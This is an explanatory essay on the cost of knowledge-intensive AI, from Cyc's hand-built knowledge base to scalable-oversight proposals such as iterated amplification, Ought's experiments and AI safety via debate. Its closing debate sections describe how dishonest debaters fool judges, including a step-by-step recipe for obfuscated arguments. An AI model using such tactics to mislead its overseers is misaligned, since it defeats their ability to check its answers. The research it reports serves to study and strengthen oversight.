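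*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with the term "knowledge engineering" for turning an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. Feigenbaum considered this work the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Because experts rarely have a list of rules ready, a knowledge engineer interviews them, drafts rules, runs the program on real cases and takes its mistakes back to the experts, often many times.

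In *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), Buchanan and Shortliffe describe MYCIN's development as "slow and not always in a forward direction". After years of work, the program had about 500 rules.

INTERNIST-1, the diagnosis program that QMR grew out of, had taken about 15 person-years by 1982 and covered about 500 diseases. By 1989, QMR had taken more than 20 person-years and covered more than 600 diseases. Both work out to seven or eight working days per disease, so the labour grew roughly in proportion to the number of diseases.

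Upkeep was the larger problem for XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. By one estimate it saved the company 40 million dollars a year. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of them changed every year, which works out to about twelve per working day, mostly because the products changed.

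Every change can also conflict with existing rules. Checking every pair of rules takes 124,750 comparisons for 500 rules and about 19 million for 6,200. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rules, which is far slower than exponential growth.

Expert systems also failed badly outside their field. One medical program diagnosed measles in a rusty car because the user had reported reddish spots. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called this brittleness. They traced both brittleness and the labour of adding knowledge to programs' lack of the general knowledge that people fall back on outside their expertise, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

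### The growth of Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write this general knowledge down. According to Stanford Magazine, MCC, a consortium of American technology companies formed to compete with Japan, funded the project. Cyc moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994.

Lenat and colleagues expected each addition to Cyc to make the next one easier. With a large knowledge base, a person could copy a similar entry and edit it instead of starting from scratch. The program could also suggest entries by analogy. For example, it could combine a general comparison between medicine and war with a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, and propose a matching rule about infections. Lenat hoped the program would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading.

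Most of what Cyc needed is too obvious for anyone to publish. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives two examples. People have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. To find such facts, Cyc's staff examined random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

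Many of these facts follow from a few general ones. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, which form about a million ordered pairs. The staff covered these pairs with one rule, that occupations are more or less separate by default, and about a thousand links such as "surgeons are doctors". They did not have to write separately that surgeons are rarely masons. For 10,000 kinds of living things, a single rule about the biological classification replaced about a hundred million statements that one kind is not another.

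| Date | Amount of knowledge | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 plan | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | about 150 person-years |
| 1986 estimate | at least 250,000 rules | at least 1,000 person-years |
| 1995 report | about 1 million axioms (statements entered by hand) | about 100 person-years |
| 2025 retrospective | about 30 million assertions | about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars |

The figures in the last row come from Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). The others are Lenat's own.

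By 1995 Lenat's team had written four times as many statements as he had estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need, with a tenth of the labour he had expected. Cyc was still not finished, so he had apparently underestimated how much knowledge it needed. The comparison is rough, because a rule in the 1986 estimate may have been a bigger unit than an axiom in the 1995 report. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, since one good generalisation can replace a million of them.

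The Cyc team wrote about 10,000 statements per person-year before 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. Labour per statement didn't rise, but the gain was modest for a project whose plan depended on existing knowledge making new knowledge much faster to add. These averages are rough because they include the work of programmers as well as the people who entered knowledge. They look much more like steady growth than exponential growth, and no theorem implies that collecting knowledge must be exponential.

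Nobody knew when to stop writing knowledge down. Lenat first expected Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s. In 1995 he said he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. Cyc still could not learn by reading on its own.

### The cost of chaining rules

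Once the rules exist, a program has to find the ones that answer a question. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer follows from a few rules of thumb:

- A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy when they see someone they love accomplish something significant, and they smile when they are happy.

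The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. With only these rules to choose from, it can make almost no useless inferences. Cyc has tens of millions of rules, and most of the ones that apply don't help it reach the contradiction. It might conclude, for example, that the daughter has a head or that her mother is older than she is.

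If r rules apply at each step and an argument takes d steps, there are rᵈ possible chains. Ten rules and ten steps give ten billion. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. With only two applicable rules at each step, there would be about 10³⁰ chains of that length. They estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc would produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and that a few more steps would produce trillions of trillions.

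The number of chains of rules can greatly overstate the work, because many chains reach the same conclusions. If the rules concern a fixed list of facts, such as whether a particular patient has a fever, a program can store each conclusion the first time it appears. This lets it find everything that follows from simple if-then rules in a number of steps proportional to the total length of the rules.

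Rules about "every person" or "some event" are harder to reason with. From the rule that every person has a mother, a program could derive a mother, her mother and so on without end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always decide whether a conclusion follows from statements of this kind, which belong to first-order logic. This is worse than exponential running time, because no time limit, however long, is enough for every case.

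Cyc's language is even more expressive and can represent sentences about what one government believes another wants. Most other systems use a simpler and faster language. Lenat kept the more expressive language and gave up completeness, the guarantee that the program will find every conclusion that follows.

### Special-purpose reasoners

To make inference fast, Cyc stores the same knowledge in several forms and uses a separate reasoning program for each kind of problem. It had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations such as "is located in". To show that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program would have to follow a chain of links from city to state to country and so on. Cyc stores all the indirect links in advance and looks up the answer in one step. For twelve places nested inside one another, this means storing 66 pairs instead of 11, which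 takes little extra space. Other reasoners use standard methods to solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

Cyc also limits the search by sorting its knowledge into contexts, such as professional hockey or the year 2023, so that it can reason within one context at a time. It also stops any reasoner that exceeds its time budget.

At first, Cyc used a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching it, and that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before the 2023 paper, his team switched the prover off. He called it an "attractive but useless nuisance" and wrote that switching it off only made Cyc run slightly faster at times.

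When Cyc was too slow on a new task, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such cumbersome steps. Their answers often became new reasoners. This reduced the computation Cyc needed but brought back the bottleneck of collecting knowledge from experts, because the 1,100 reasoners are themselves hand-written knowledge about how to solve particular kinds of problems.

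### Lenat's defence and the critics' case

Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc, unlike language models, can list every step behind an answer, along with the source of each fact and rule. It can also reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had.

Their most substantial example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had found many statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but most were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in their data.

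Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc could explain a given link exponentially faster than it could propose causal chains without a target. One possible reason is that when both ends of a chain are given, a program can search from each end and stop when the two searches meet. With ten options per step, a ten-step search from one end covers 10 billion chains, while two five-step searches cover 200,000. Lenat and Marcus give no figure for how many of Cyc's explanations were right.

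A visible chain of reasoning can also be wrong, because nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions. If each of a hundred steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole argument holds only 37% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific ones. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Fred's town speak Basque, Cyc concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque, provided someone has entered that exception.

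Liu judges the project a failure. He found no evidence of general intelligence after forty years and no results on public benchmarks. He also found that the known commercial uses relied on standard methods for combining databases and retrieving information, which companies such as Oracle and IBM also sell. One such use, from 2004 to 2008, was a database of terrorist groups. Users typed a question and picked the closest matches from the fragments of logic Cyc suggested.

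Secrecy makes both cases hard to check. In 2015, Ernest Davis and Marcus himself wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company "lukewarm" and suggests its closed system may be one reason. Cycorp may have abilities it never demonstrated, though it had four decades and a strong commercial motive to demonstrate them.

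Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often too narrow or shallow, and that Cyc is slower than chatbots and worse at understanding ordinary language. Poor language understanding did the most damage to Lenat's plan, because Cyc could learn from books only by translating their sentences into its own logic. Lenat had expected that enough common sense would make this translation possible. Language models instead became good at handling ordinary text by training on huge amounts of it, without a hand-written store of common sense.

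### Language models as rule writers

Lenat and Marcus proposed that language models do part of the translation into Cyc's language. They asked GPT-3 to translate the question of whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on 25 September 2022. The output looked right at first glance, but it had the date, rather than a person, touching the object. Several relation names were also wrong, and nothing stood for "you". Lenat and Marcus thought that repairing such output might still be easier for Cyc than translating the English sentence from scratch. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this example is weak evidence about newer models.

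Language models have done better at writing down common sense in plain English. In 2021, Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 produce about 6.5 million short statements, such as that someone who starts running will get in shape. They then trained a smaller network on people's judgments to filter out the bad ones. Human raters accepted 96.4% of the roughly 2.5 million statements that passed the strictest filter, and 86.8% of those in a similar collection written by people.

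That is more statements than Cyc's staff had written by 1995, at a small fraction of the labour. But they are loose English phrases, without the logical form and stated contexts that let Cyc build long arguments. At 96.4% accuracy, an argument using twenty of them would have about a 48% chance of containing no false statements.

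## What does a judgment cost when people split it into subquestions?

Cyc's staff spent decades writing knowledge down before anyone needed it. Another approach is to wait for a question, split it into smaller ones, and have each person answer one from what they already know. Ought (2018) tried this with reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but volunteers who split it up, generally spending 90 seconds on each piece, needed at least one to two hours.

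Harder questions need deeper trees of subquestions, and the number of subquestions can grow exponentially with depth. Iterated amplification is a proposal for getting the answer such a tree would give without working through the whole tree.

### Iterated amplification

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, whose network guides a tree search and then learns to predict the moves the search chooses. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

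Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replaced the tree search with a person who asks subquestions:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of a model answer these, and the person combines the answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), this combination of a person and a model M has the name Amp(M).
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, in a single pass. This step is called distillation.
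4. The person starts again with the improved model.

Suppose every question splits into ten, and the model begins by imitating a person who answers alone. After one round, it imitates a person with ten helpers. After six rounds, one pass of the model imitates a tree of 1,111,111 questions, although nobody asked more than ten subquestions at a time. Each round makes the imitated tree about ten times larger, while the work needed to produce one training answer stays the same.

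Splitting a judgment into subquestions doesn't have to be efficient to help with training. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that if ten copies of a model working together do only slightly better than one copy, their joint answer is still a useful training target.

Christiano's reason for involving a person is safety. The rules of Go define winning, so a program can search for winning moves. Nobody has a comparable formula for what people want from an AI system, and a powerful search for the highest score under a flawed formula could do harm. Christiano hoped that a model trained to imitate a person who thinks for longer would become more capable while still acting in line with what the person wants.

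A reader of his post pointed out a weakness in the comparison. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides play badly, so the network's judgments can be checked against the result. But a tree of subquestions about a transport policy doesn't produce a result that people could use to check their judgments.

### Can a model learn to search a bigger tree?

In 2018, Christiano, the cryptographer Wei Dai and others discussed online whether the scheme could handle problems that seem to need an exponential search. Suppose the task is to find a string of zeros and ones that passes a given test. A person can split it into finding a solution that starts with 0 and finding one that starts with 1, then split each of those by the second digit, and so on. Each extra digit doubles the number of strings to test, which reaches 1,048,576 at 20 digits.

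One participant proposed starting with short strings. The person and the model search all of them, and the model learns which parts of the tree rarely contain a solution. In the next round, the model skips those parts, so the same amount of work covers longer strings. Repeating this could make training take much less total work than one full search at the final length.

Dai replied that the model might be unable to reuse what it had learned. Suppose it has learned that the first digit of a 20-digit solution is almost always 1 if t has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, which halves the search. For a 21-digit problem, it asks one copy of itself for a solution starting with 0 and another for a solution starting with 1. The shortcut only predicts the first digit, which each question already specifies, so each copy has to search all 1,048,576 strings for the other 20 digits. The total is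 2,097,152, the same as a full search without the shortcut. The model could drop one of the two questions if it could put the shortcut into words, but the shortcut is stored in its weights, where the model cannot read it.

The other participant suggested also training the model to estimate how likely a search of a given branch is to find a solution. Before splitting, the model would make this estimate for the strings starting with 0 and for those starting with 1, then try the more promising branch first. Game-tree search programs use value networks in the same way. If the estimates were always right, the 21-digit problem would take 42 of them, two per digit. If they were right only 90% of the time at each digit, a single descent would find the solution about one time in nine, and the model would otherwise have to go back and try other branches. The participant acknowledged that this shortens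 the average search but not the worst case.

Dai objected that the fix works only for shortcuts whose form the designers know in advance. A model might learn an algorithm that turns t into a short list of guesses, and an estimate for each branch may not capture that. The participant replied that losing some shortcuts is acceptable as long as enough survive to deepen the search in every round. AlphaGo's original move-prediction network hadn't learned everything human experts knew, but it had learned enough to guide the search. The participant conceded that, at some levels of ability, an ordinary model might solve problems that an amplified one could not.

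Christiano said he would accept failure on tasks that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) could not solve either. Some limit of this kind is probably unavoidable. If the test is quick to run, deciding whether any string passes it is the general form of an NP problem, so theorists do not expect any reasonably small model to answer correctly for every test and every input. It is still unclear how often the problems people care about have shortcuts that carry over from small cases to large ones.

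### Translating a sentence

Dai also asked how the scheme would translate a text. Current models learn to translate from pairs of matching sentences, without anyone explaining the grammar. Christiano proposed going from the source text to its meaning, then to the target text. Dai gave him a deliberately ambiguous twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time".

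Christiano's method tries every way of splitting the sentence in two. For each split, the person asks what the left part could mean, what the right part could mean, and how plausible each combination is. Other copies of the person answer by splitting the parts again, down to single words.

A twenty-word sentence can be cut in 19 places, and each part longer than one word can be cut again. If each copy works out its answer from scratch, the tree contains 3¹⁹, or about 1.16 billion, questions about the meaning of a phrase. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so storing each answer the first time would remove almost all the repetition, as it does when computing Fibonacci numbers recursively. A model trained on these questions would also save most of the work, because it would answer each one in a single pass.

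That count covers only the cuts. Christiano would have copies judge which meaning is plausible by considering what would follow from each one and looking up similar phrases in large collections of text. He said he wasn't sure the method would find the second meaning Dai had in mind without a very large search of that kind.

Dai had two objections. First, rebuilding translation from linguistics might require an ability that is harder to learn than translation itself. A model can learn to translate from examples, but nobody had shown that one could learn linguistics well enough to do this. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification. The scheme might be able to produce good translations in principle but still fall behind a model trained directly on sentence pairs.

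Dai's other objection was that mistakes in a tree of subquestions are hard to trace. If a customer sends back a bad translation from a neural network, gradient descent can adjust every weight that contributed to it. In the tree, the person's way of splitting questions is fixed, and the fault could be in any of the answers. Suppose one large branch estimated how likely meaning A was, another did the same for meaning B, and the customer says the system chose the wrong one. The complaint doesn't show which of the many answers beneath those estimates was wrong. A programmer debugging hand-written translation software can check each intermediate result against their own feel for the language, but each person in the tree sees only a small part of the problem.

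Another participant proposed running several versions of each question to catch careless errors. Dai answered that this fails if linguists as a whole are wrong about some concept, because every version then contains the same error. The participant also suggested working backwards from the correct translation and asking at each point how the answers below would have to change. This would take about as much work as running the whole tree forwards, which nobody does because the tree is too large, so the method would need its own shortcut.

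### Learning the prior

A model trained on billions of examples picks up patterns that no person has time to find. In 2020 Christiano proposed learning the prior, a way to give people access to such patterns. Developers would put the patterns into a text that people could read and use to make predictions.

Researchers who simplified the proposal, which they called imitative generalization, illustrated it with dog breeds. Suppose every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. The rule that huskies are big fluffy dogs that look like wolves fits the training labels perfectly, and so does the rule that any picture with white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. A network may learn either rule, but a person would find the second one absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

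The procedure has three steps:

1. People judge how plausible a text z is before they see any data. They also judge how likely a label y is for a photograph x if z is true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment.
2. A program searches for the z that maximises log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the labelled examples.
3. People use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate them.

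Nobody has to consider more than one photograph at a time, although the text reflects all of them. When two rules fit the data equally well, human judgment of their plausibility decides between them, but a difference in fit can easily outweigh that judgment. Suppose the snow rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of 100 huskies, and the wolf rule gives 0.90. The data then favour the snow rule by a factor of about 220, which rises to about 3 × 10²³ for 1,000 huskies.

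The main difficulty is the length of the text, which Christiano imagined might run to trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 33,000 years of full-time work to read a trillion words. He therefore suggested that a second model supply any part of the text on request, so that nobody has to write it all out. People would consult it through amplification or through debate between AI systems. He preferred to organise the text as a hierarchy, in which each entry expands into simpler ones until a person can read them. This hierarchy is another exponentially large tree, and nobody ever expands all of it.

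Without such a text, the judgment takes even more work, because whenever a question depended on patterns in the data, the tree of subquestions would need a branch that goes through the entire training set.

Some knowledge is also very hard to put into words. A text that taught a blind person to recognise dogs would have to explain how to detect edges by arithmetic on pixels. The dog-breed researchers therefore considered letting z be a network with notes on what its parts do, for example that one part responds to pointed ears. Christiano also came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network and be roughly as large. Someone would then have to work out what the network's parts mean, the same obstacle as in writing a network out as rules. Christiano wrote that his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that the idea would work.

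### An experiment with algorithms

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks whose correct answers are easy to compute. They used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to split each question into subquestions.

| Task at full size | Questions the algorithm split |
|---|---|
| Repeat a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times and find where one item ends up | 7,000 |
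| Find the value of a variable defined through a chain of 64 assignments | 6,000 |
| Find the root of the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern | 10,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 63 shuffles, the algorithm works out where it is after 31, then where that position leads after 31 more, and looks up the last shuffle. Splitting each of those subquestions the same way, down to single shuffles, takes 63 lookups in total. During training, the algorithm queries the model twice and makes one lookup, however many shuffles there are.

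The models learned all five tasks. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question. If people had to supply these examples, amplification would save a great deal of labour. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

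The final model is no easier to check than one trained in the ordinary way. It is trained only to match the answers, so it may solve the task by a completely different route from the one it learned from. The researchers count this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately. But people can read only the steps of the training process, not the steps behind the model's answers.

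The experiment also gives no evidence about whether people can split questions that have no known algorithm. One example in the paper is comparing two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask about the cost, the routes and the likely delays, but would still have to decide how much each one matters.

### Experiments with people

Ought tested splitting work among volunteers. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, nearly all on SAT questions. The volunteers finished only a few of the questions they attempted. In a separate project, 98 people signed up to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relays, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone, so we can't tell from this result how much splitting the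 work hurt.

By 2019, Ought had concluded that splitting any interesting task would take an extremely large tree, and had switched to splitting the evaluation of finished answers. In the new set-up, described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each, the experts again gave competing answers, and another judge chose between them in the same way.

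These trees also grew too large. If every judge asked all six questions, a tree with four levels below the original question would involve 1,555 judgments. One real tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought then had the experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest.

In the next experiment, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert and trees with at most two levels. An expert read a review and made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender. The expert supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in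 all.

| What the judges saw | Steps per claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 4.2 on average | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges rarely accepted a false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings afterwards, separately for each row. Three other rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

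Some of the failures came from the splitting itself. Short quotations about "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. Other parts of the review made clear that the characters were adults, but that evidence was scattered, and no single quotation was enough to correct the impression. In another review, a paragraph described one small humiliation after another in the heroine's life. Someone reading the whole review would easily see that the paragraph was favourable to the film, but no single sentence showed this.

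Ought expected larger trees and written explanations to help, and planned further experiments. Dai commented on Evans's post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

### A million steps without an error

In 2019, Ought also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions such as "Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last?" into subquestions. The system looked up the subquestions on Google and correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard collection.

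Later models can carry out a plan of over a million small steps if someone gives them the plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out all the moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

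Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next copy. For each move, the program collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, because they often came from confused reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

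The voting made this possible. If a copy is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With one error per thousand moves and no voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

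Voting works best on very small pieces. If each copy makes m moves before a vote, all m must be right, so the expected computation grows exponentially with m. With a 1% error rate per move, giving each copy a thousand moves instead of one multiplies the computation by more than ten thousand.

The formula holds only if each copy is right more often than wrong on every step and different copies make mistakes independently. Even here, the second condition was only roughly true. Some moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Ought's judges were much further from meeting these conditions. Under one of Ought's scoring rules, they accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and more votes do not correct a mistake that most judges make.

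*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the Hanoi result as an example of a general design in which a system splits a task and cross-checks every part. But its theorems cover checks that follow fixed logical rules, not voting among random samples.

The models also had very little to judge. Every prompt included the strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setup to separate following a plan from inventing one. They also tried a more general version in which some copies propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. They describe its first results, on multiplying long numbers, as promising. Multiplication, like the puzzle, has a textbook method for breaking it into steps, but the volunteers had none for judging the tone of a film review.

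## Can a checker avoid the cost by following a single line of argument?

Ought's experts ended up following a single path through their tree of questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had already proposed a scheme that always follows a single path. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. With b possible statements at each of d turns, there are bᵈ possible debates, but the person reads only the d statements of one debate.

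The debaters must do the search that the judge skips. Debate also relies on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In 2020, trials with people revealed a way of lying for which this claim does not hold. Two later versions of debate address the problem by adding assumptions.

### One path through the tree

If a strong Go program recommends a move, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply it knows, and the two copies can alternate moves until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score.

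One game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree because each side chooses the move that is worst for the other. If the loser had a better line, they would have played it. A game between weak players provides much less evidence.

Two programs can test a chess fortress in the same way. One attacks and the other defends until the defender can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. The judge follows fifty moves by each side and needs to know only the rules.

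In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches, prices or other countries. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, because she has given up defending Alaska, and this rule keeps the debate on one path.

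Developers would train the debaters through self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The trained model could then answer questions without holding a debate.

### What debate can decide

To find the theoretical limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If the debaters make no statements, the judge can decide only problems in P. If one debater may propose a solution for the judge to check, it can decide problems in NP. Each further round of reply adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy, and when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. It cannot decide more, because searching all possible debates takes only polynomial memory.

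Counting primes is one example. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512. If she gives the correct number, 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, one too many, so Bob picks that half. Wherever she puts the error, ten halvings lead to a single number she is wrong about, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes a hundred halvings.

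Two debaters can also settle a game with a limited number of moves by playing it. Without a move limit, chess on an n by n board can take exponentially many moves, so a debate of polynomial length would end before the game did. That version of chess is EXPTIME-complete, so such debates cannot decide it unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, which few theorists expect.

Debate can settle harder problems if the debaters can question copies of each other. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 that introduced this method, called cross-examination. Bob can question a saved copy of Alice that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. In chess, if Alice wrongly claims that White wins, her copies' answers about some position will conflict with their answers about the positions one move later, and Bob only has to ask about those positions. Debate with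 cross-examination can solve any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. NEXP contains EXPTIME.

These results measure only the judge's work. Bob can pick the wrong half of the range only if he knows how many primes each half contains.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. Two players saw the whole image and argued for different digits by taking turns revealing one pixel to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel's value.

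The players were search programs. For each move they tried 10,000 continuations and ran the judge on the results, so they had its exact outputs when choosing the move.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is not fully comparable with the judge's score on random pixels, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, which is easier. But the liar could also pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. In the third column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and debate still helped by 11 to 15 points.

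The large gain from making the liar commit fits the theory, because a liar who can change the story depending on how the debate goes has many more ways to win.

Successful lies in the six-pixel game clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for example. An honest player could have refuted this by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only pixels from the pen stroke. The judge could be fooled when the decisive evidence was something missing, as Ought's judges were with the film reviews.

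### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes 2020 experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. A fixed format stopped debaters from dodging questions, and cross-examination stopped them from changing what their words meant. No rule change stopped dishonest debaters from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

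The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. A standard test quickly shows that it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. The smaller factor is below about 2¹⁰²⁴, so anyone who could always pick the right half would find it after about 1,024 halvings. Nobody knows how to do this in a feasible amount of time. A debater who guesses each time has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of ending at the false step. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement and the liar wins.

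The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments either. A dishonest opponent can claim that a correct proof must contain an error somewhere, just as an honest opponent does with a flawed proof. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably convince the judge that the proof of "no factors" is suspiciously hard to check. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. Debaters could produce them with a simple recipe:

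1. Choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim would really help the argument and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that it is true and implies the answer, and repeat.

If the answer is wrong, ten such claims contain about five false ones on average, enough to support a false conclusion. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, the tree had about 30 points when less than half of it was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to side with the honest debater.

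Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify by going through the argument themselves. The corresponding complexity class is MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. Barnes and Christiano think iterated amplification has the same problem.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and ask how little human judgment is needed within it. In the basic version, Alice writes out her entire argument. Bob reads all of it and names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

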